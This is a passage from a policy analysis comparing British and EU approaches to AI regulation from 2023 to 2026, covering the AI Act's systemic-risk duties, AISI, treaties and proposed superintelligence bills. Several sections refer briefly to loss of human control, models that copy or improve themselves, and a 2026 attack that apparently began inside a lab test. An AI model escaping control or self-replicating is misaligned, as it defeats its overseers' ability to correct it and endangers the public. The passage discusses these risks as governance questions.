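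The EU, France, Germany and Italy all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) shows Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, posing for the group photograph with the French and German economy ministers. The text they endorsed covered more than frontier risk. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls in its opening paragraph for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", almost von der Leyen's phrase. It also welcomes efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms".

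Sunak and von der Leyen did differ in emphasis, but they were not as far apart as a choice between extinction and rights implies. The summits they called show the difference more clearly than their vocabulary does. Sunak convened his to find what the UK Government called "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", and his list of attendees included no trade unions. In her September speech, von der Leyen announced a 2024 summit of employers and trade unions to discuss labour shortages and "new challenges stemming from AI". Sunak treated extreme risk as a subject in its own right, while von der Leyen used it as one more reason for a law she already wanted.

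### What they paid for

The difference between the institutions was much larger. By November 2023 Britain had put £100 million into a team that could examine frontier models but had no legal powers. The Commission had no similar team. It founded its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, mainly to help implement and supervise the AI Act, and was preparing to use its legal powers before it had many testers.

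Rachovitsa describes AISI as the only well-resourced institute of its kind. She counts seven more that governments founded over the following two years, and France's is the only one in an EU country. Britain spent far less on the regulators who would have to deal with biased hiring software.

Britain had public institutions that worked on rights. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had worked since 2020 with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Together they developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council later adopted. So British researchers helped build one of Europe's main tools for the rights framing in the same years that Sunak turned to frontier risk, though their work had a much smaller place in his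 AI diplomacy than the Taskforce did.

Data protection authorities also responded differently under nearly identical laws. At the end of March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Britain's authority published a list of questions for developers to ask themselves. French and German authorities made enquiries but did not impose a ban, so in this case they were closer to the British regulator than to the Italian one.

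The continent was also divided over large models. In June 2023, some of Europe's biggest companies warned in an open letter that the AI Act would hold back innovation. The French, German and Italian governments later resisted the binding duties the European Parliament wanted.

The usual contrast is most accurate for institutions. Britain set up a laboratory to study frontier risk, while the EU set up an authority to enforce a law that was mostly about other things.

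### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Just after the Bletchley summit, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch called the AI Act a better approach because it took account of immediate harms and human rights. He described it as a law that sorts AI systems by how people use them. This was a fair description of the 2021 draft, but it left out the rules for the models themselves, which legislators were by then also negotiating. Marsh was therefore comparing Sunak's newest policy with the oldest part of the Act. Legislators reached a deal in December, five weeks after the summit.

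The final Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission explains systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. This category of models is close to "frontier AI" as British officials defined it in October 2023. The Act describes the relevant capabilities as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the British definition uses the same verbs.

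Officials cannot test every model before deciding which rules apply to it, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a shortcut. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. The threshold is 100 times the one the Commission's guidelines use to treat a language model as general-purpose.

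Computing power is a rough measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data might be more useful to someone making a weapon than a much larger chatbot. The Commission can therefore add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must also adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it, and has since put the figure under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

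*Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, gives the developer of such a model four additional duties:

- test the model by current methods, including deliberate attempts to make it behave badly
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise while the model is in development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model, and the hardware it depends on, against attack

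Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. They run the tests themselves, which is close to the "marking their own homework" that Sunak complained about in 2023. Unlike AISI, the Commission has legal powers to check the tests and fine developers who fail to run them.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The fullest list of these risks is in *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's AI Act site. A recital is part of a law's preamble, so it guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. Recital 110 mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves. The same sentence also lists bias, discrimination, disinformation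 and harm to privacy.

The drafters attributed this list to "international approaches" without naming them. Much of its wording matches a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Britain, France, Germany and Italy all belong to the G7, and the EU takes part in its work. The EU law therefore borrowed its language on frontier risk from a text that British officials had also agreed to.

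The largest event the recital describes is a chain reaction that harms a whole city, community or field of activity. That would be a catastrophe, but far short of human extinction, which the recital does not mention. Its list is open-ended, though, and a serious loss of control could do more damage than such a chain reaction.

Suppose a model can help someone make a pathogen. Under the 2021 draft, its developer would have had no duty to check for this unless the model served one of the listed high-risk purposes. Under the final Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model has to test for such dangers and reduce them. In Britain in 2024, the developer of the same model could choose whether to let AISI examine it.

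The EU's AI Act has a gap because it is based on market law. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that kept a dangerous model in its own laboratory might therefore have no duties to the Commission, although people could lose control of a model there too. The duties also applied only from 2 August 2025, so they were not in force when people were drawing the contrast with Britain.

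The Act's structure still reflects its origins. As adopted in 2024, it had 44 articles on high-risk systems and six on general-purpose models. Counting articles is a crude measure, since a short article can impose an expensive duty, but it supports the view that the Act's drafters were mainly concerned with uses such as hiring and credit.

### British law on discrimination and privacy

In 2023, a woman rejected for a job by biased software had much the same protection in Leeds as in Lyon, because Britain had kept the GDPR and both Britain and France banned discrimination at work. In Leeds, she could take the employer to a tribunal under the Equality Act 2010 without showing that anyone had meant to disadvantage women. She could not yet rely on the EU's AI Act in Lyon, because its duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026.

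British ministers used this argument themselves. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that people could already enforce their human rights in British courts, which interpret those rights flexibly as technology changes (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). This is true, but the Human Rights Act mostly binds public bodies, and a rejected job applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can sue. The AI Act puts duties on the seller before anyone applies. Lawyers advising the Ada Lovelace Institute found such gaps in British protection in 2023.

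| Situation | British law by the end of 2024 | EU law by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software unfairly rejects a job applicant | Data protection and equality law | Data protection and equality law; duties on the seller adopted but not yet in force |
| A company trains a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No specific duty to test the model or report incidents | Duties to test it, reduce risks and report incidents adopted but not yet in force |

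The usual contrast misdescribes Britain's legal position more than the EU's. Sunak's interest in frontier risk did not lead to a law on it, and people in Britain still had rights without an AI law. The EU added new duties on both frontier risk and rights. In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a British government's plans for legislation, promised requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (UKTN, 2024). By then the EU had adopted such requirements. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, by barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, described Britain as "playing catch up" with the EU on frontier risk.

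### The Council of Europe treaty

Britain and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. Its committee of ministers adopted the text in May 2024, when Sunak was still prime minister, so his government helped negotiate a rights treaty while it was promoting frontier safety. Labour ministers signed the treaty two months after taking office.

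In the UK government's *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), ministers presented the treaty as protection against misinformation and biased data. They also cited Bletchley and AISI as evidence of British leadership, apparently seeing no conflict between the two agendas. They promised that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once Britain ratified the treaty. For example, the Ministry of Justice said parts of the Online Safety Act could be used to deal better with biased AI, according to the Law Gazette.

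The treaty is weaker than the phrase "legally binding" suggests. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that it had loopholes and no means of enforcement. Governments also have some choice over how to deal with private companies. Norway said it would apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU said it would meet its obligation on private companies through the AI Act. A British company that sells hiring software might face few new duties even after ratification.

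The treaty was also not yet in force two years after it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no others in October 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states.

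Governments that sign a treaty gain a reputation for supporting binding rules before the rules bind them. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). International law still requires signatories to avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose. The article also gives ordinary reasons for delay, such as parliamentary votes and legal checks, and almost every signatory was as slow as Britain.

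The two signatures show that British and EU officials accepted the same principles, but they are poor evidence that both would have given people the same protection. The EU could ratify fairly easily because it had already passed the AI Act, while Britain had no equivalent law to cite. According to Westminster Brief, when a member of the House of Lords asked in June 2026 about the timing of ratification, the minister replied that the convention "does not create new human rights obligations". That reply is hard to reconcile with the 2024 promise to strengthen existing laws, unless ministers had since decided that those laws were already enough.

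## Did British and EU framings converge after 2024?

By the end of 2026, British and EU leaders were describing frontier AI in almost the same words, but their laws had moved further apart. The EU's duties for the most capable models came into force, while the bill Labour had promised in Britain never appeared. The shared language dates mostly from the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations. The EU had started writing detailed rules about the same dangers well before then.

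### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks, but gives little detail about how. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill the gap. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for developers of the most capable ones.

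A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to take these steps:

1. Write a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. Identify the risks its model could pose. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.
3. Test the model for each risk, in most cases with help from independent evaluators.
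4. Compare the results with the limits it set, and hold the model back if the risk is too high.
5. Send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

The company must also report serious incidents. It has two days to do so if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as theft of the model's weights, and ten days for a death.

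The EU's rules for the largest models put the frontier-risk framing first, a year before the attacks of 2026. The four risks that developers must assess under those rules are much the same dangers that Britain's Taskforce worked on in 2023. Discrimination is not one of the four, although a developer also has to consider whether its model threatens fundamental rights.

Some people who had shaped British policy also helped write the Code. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, and those who led the work on safety included Yoshua Bengio, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board; Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up AISI; Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*; and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley session on risks to society. This is better evidence of influence than the grants and former jobs that journalists documented in 2023, because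 these experts were responsible for the text. They still had to work within the Act's definition of systemic risk, which legislators had already settled.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does. The Code also lets each company set its own limit for acceptable risk, so two developers could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions about release.

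### Enforcement for models, delay for hiring software

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 7 per cent maximum applies to banned practices such as social scoring, though some press reports gave it as the maximum for these duties.

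The Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. This shows that it intends to use its powers, but is little evidence of how strict it will be, since a request takes almost no effort and may lead to no further action.

Six days before those powers began, the EU postponed much of the rest of the Act. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, from August 2026 to December 2027. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Legislators also used the package to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

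In 2026 Britain and the EU both kept working on frontier models while loosening or delaying rules on the harms that had worried EU officials in 2021. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties on sellers of hiring software, so a woman in Lyon whom biased software rejects for a job still cannot rely on them. Britain has never adopted equivalent duties, and a woman rejected the same way in Leeds has had slightly weaker protection since February 2026, when the government relaxed the rule on fully automated decisions.

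### Von der Leyen and "pace the frontier"

Ursula von der Leyen spent one sentence on the risk of extinction from AI in her 2023 address to the European Parliament. On 16 September 2026 she spent much longer on advanced AI. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves. She called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks.

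The slogan came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" had appeared four days earlier. Von der Leyen openly relied on the industry's view, saying that chief executives were themselves asking to slow down on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she argued. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale".

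Crider has a point, because a company that already leads may gain if everyone slows down. But in 2023 OpenAI and Google lobbied Brussels to weaken the rules on their models. When companies argue for limits on their own work, their warnings are at least harder to dismiss as a way of avoiding regulation. This argument would be stronger if the companies also accepted limits written by others.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory raised a different objection. He found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook", a reference to the Omnibus. She could answer that the Omnibus left the duties on the most capable models in place, but those duties would not help the job applicant in Lyon.

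Members of the European Parliament gave the speech a mixed response. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market but cannot stop a Californian company from training one.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology policy, has claimed that the AI Act is sufficient. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, disagrees. He welcomed von der Leyen's directness but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for dealing with any system whose developer cannot show that people would stay in control of it.

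The 2026 incidents support Uuk's position more than Virkkunen's. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's own tests. Because the Act has a gap for research models, the Commission might have no duty to enforce it in such a case.

Von der Leyen also said she wanted to "team up on model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security and much more" with Canada, the United Kingdom and others. The EU had reason to seek this help, because it had legal power over developers but no body with AISI's experience of testing their models. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the Berlin think tank interface, warned in the same article that Europe needs enough technical expertise of its own, since the ability to evaluate AI systems builds up over time.

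### The British bill that never came

By December 2025 Labour had still not introduced the bill it promised in 2024 on the most powerful AI models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed the delay on "competing priorities" and went well beyond Labour's manifesto by calling for a law against the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

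According to Westminster Brief, when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to AISI and a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to Mondaq, because the current session of Parliament began only in May 2026. Unless ministers add a bill to this session, Britain will probably have no general AI law before 2028.

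On 8 September the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel, who had already proposed an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, nobody could develop, deploy or operate superintelligent AI in Britain. The government could monitor and restrict "precursors" and would have to seek an international ban.

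According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to British security. This avoids arguments about how intelligent a machine is. Read literally, however, the definition could also cover systems far short of superintelligence, such as an agent that can disable a power network.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham in support of the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Sobel counted more than 125 parliamentarians in a wider coalition that supported ControlAI's call for binding rules. They presented superintelligence as a threat to national security, the terms in which British officials had found it easiest to discuss AI since 2023.

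The government refused to support a ban. In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) noted that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, and six weeks later it added AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, normally a bill's first full debate, on 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, and Burnham did not adopt the ban later that month.

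ControlAI's campaign was easier to trace than the effective-altruist networks' work in 2023, with a published draft, a letter and a list of supporters, but it did not persuade ministers. MPs can be easier to persuade than the few people in government who decide what Parliament has time to pass.

### Had Britain already banned superintelligence?

At Labour's conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

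John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, says in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. So training a frontier model in Britain is expensive and legally risky, but not forbidden.

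Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty at first alleged that Stability had infringed its copyright by training the model on Getty's pictures. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain and dropped that claim.

The case shows a larger problem with Narayan's argument. If copyright makes it costly to train a model in Britain, the company can train it elsewhere. People in Britain could still use the model, and attackers abroad could use it against them. Neither of his reasons depends on how dangerous a system is, so a minister who thought superintelligence should be illegal would probably want stronger ones. Both reasons would also stop applying if the government attracted more data centres and relaxed copyright law.

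### Two committees ask for a law

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It justified the bill by citing the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights by artificial intelligence systems" (quoted by Mondaq). No British minister had made this argument so directly since 2023, though it would have fit the European Commission's framing in 2021.

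The Joint Committee on Human Rights looked beyond familiar harms such as biased hiring. Its published transcripts show that it took evidence from Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people could never reliably control superintelligence. The two framings can overlap here because the European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to protect life, so a danger to millions of people can be a matter of rights as well as security.

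The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November, arguing from economic growth. Its report, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted the safeguards. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies used different thresholds for safety and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

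The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards. EU law already deals with several of them, at least in part.

| What the MPs found missing in Britain | EU position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal power to access models | The Commission can demand access and evaluate a model |
| Independent checks on developers' safety claims | The Code expects outside evaluators in most cases; the Commission can appoint its own |
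| Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents |
| Power to halt unsafe development and release | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model on the market; its power over earlier stages is weaker |
| Adequate protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

The committee asked for a bill in the next session to create a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and tests as well as stop a release. In that respect the bill would go further than the AI Act, and it would cover attacks that start inside a company's own laboratory. Ministers may not act on the request.

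### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham spoke about AI at the United Nations in September, but British commentators thought the subject became urgent for him only in the last week of November. On Friday 27 November a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions led officials to take some online services down. On Sunday AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks. He read from it to a committee of senior MPs on Monday, and the government published the letter that afternoon.

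The directors gave their heavily hedged warning about loss of control partly because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, the Straits Times reports. It says this has made the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement one that "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI is part of a government department, and its staff benefit when ministers take their subject seriously. But they have also tested more frontier models than almost anyone outside the companies, and they could have written a more confident letter if they had only wanted attention.

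Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack showed that the attackers had used AI tools. According to Vanguard (2026), benefit and pension payments were unaffected. Nobody had yet established who was responsible. The attack fits poorly with the letter, because criminals or a foreign state using AI to break into a ministry are in control of the AI. Burnham used evidence of misuse to introduce an argument about loss of control.

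10 Downing Street lists four "guardrails" on which he wanted urgent international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami in December 2026. Burnham also created an AI Cabinet Committee and said he would chair it. That gives AI policy a permanent place at the centre of government, whereas in 2023 it depended on a small team with access to the prime minister.

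The EU already makes the second guardrail a legal duty for developers of the most capable models, and its Code of Practice covers most of the third. Burnham was asking the G20 to agree on principles that a developer in Britain could still ignore. At home, he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. None of the four guardrails mentions discrimination or a person's right to contest a decision, though the second and third would give regulators information useful for both.

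The November budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

### The UK-EU agreement of 20 November

Ten days before Burnham's statement, he and EU leaders agreed in Brussels on a large package covering trade, energy and security. AI appears only in the sentence announcing the planned digital partnership. The wording quoted by techUK includes AI security and safety among the areas the partnership could cover, alongside quantum technology, digital wallets and online safety.

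The wording does not commit either side to joint tests or common rules. The leaders name democracy, the rule of law and human rights as common values in the opening of the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). But the digital paragraph, as techUK quotes it, does not mention discrimination or due process, and the new partnership starts, at least on paper, from Britain's preferred subject.

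Britain and the EU also remain competitors. techUK, which represents British technology companies, fears that a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI could eliminate nearly half of projected British growth over five years. A trade body has reason to choose an alarming estimate, but the dispute is real. EU officials want to rely less on foreign suppliers, which since Brexit include British ones.

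### Lasting convergence or a shared shock?

Britain and the EU came closer together in some respects and drifted apart in others.

| | Britain in late 2026 | EU in late 2026 | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' language | "Humans must always retain control" | "Pace the frontier" | Closer |
| Institutions | AISI tests models but has no legal powers | AI Office has legal powers but less testing experience | Still different, and now complementary |
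| Law on the most capable models | No duty to test models | Duties in force, with fines | Further apart |
| Law on hiring software | Existing law, with looser rules on automated decisions | Existing law, with the AI Act's new duties postponed | Slightly further apart |

Officials in London and Brussels may have come to a lasting agreement about which AI risks matter most, or their leaders may have reacted to the same frightening events while their legal systems kept developing separately.

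The leaders' speeches support the second reading. In 2025 von der Leyen described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence", while British ministers talked mainly about growth. Both sides then became alarmed within months of each other, after the same incidents, and the same company heads explained what those incidents meant. Amodei gave von der Leyen her slogan. He also spoke to Burnham two days before the November statement and endorsed it afterwards.

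Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since July. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the *Financial Times* recalled that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office, and Tom Ough thought it had taken the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". Because his view changed so quickly, he could lose interest if a year passed without a major incident.

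The institutions and rules support the first reading. British governments under three prime ministers have funded AISI. The EU adopted its duties on frontier models in 2024 and its Code in 2025, when von der Leyen's main public theme was European independence. Officials in both places kept working on the same short list of dangers whatever their leaders talked about.

The evidence suggests that British and EU framings have partly converged. Their agreement on what could go wrong with frontier models is likely to last, because it is reflected in EU law and in the work of a well-funded British institute, though the leaders' urgency may fade. The two sides show little sign of converging on law, since Britain declined to legislate before the incidents and has so far responded to them mainly with money, diplomacy and an amendment on cyber security.

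The EU moved further than Britain. It added the dangers that Sunak had emphasised to a law about products and rights, and people from the British debate helped with the details. Parliamentary committees asked British ministers to move towards the EU's approach by turning their concern into enforceable duties, but ministers have not agreed. The next King's Speech will be a better test of their intentions than the Manchester summit, because summits nearly always produce a declaration, while a bill would take up parliamentary time and lose ministers some of the goodwill of the companies on which AISI depends.
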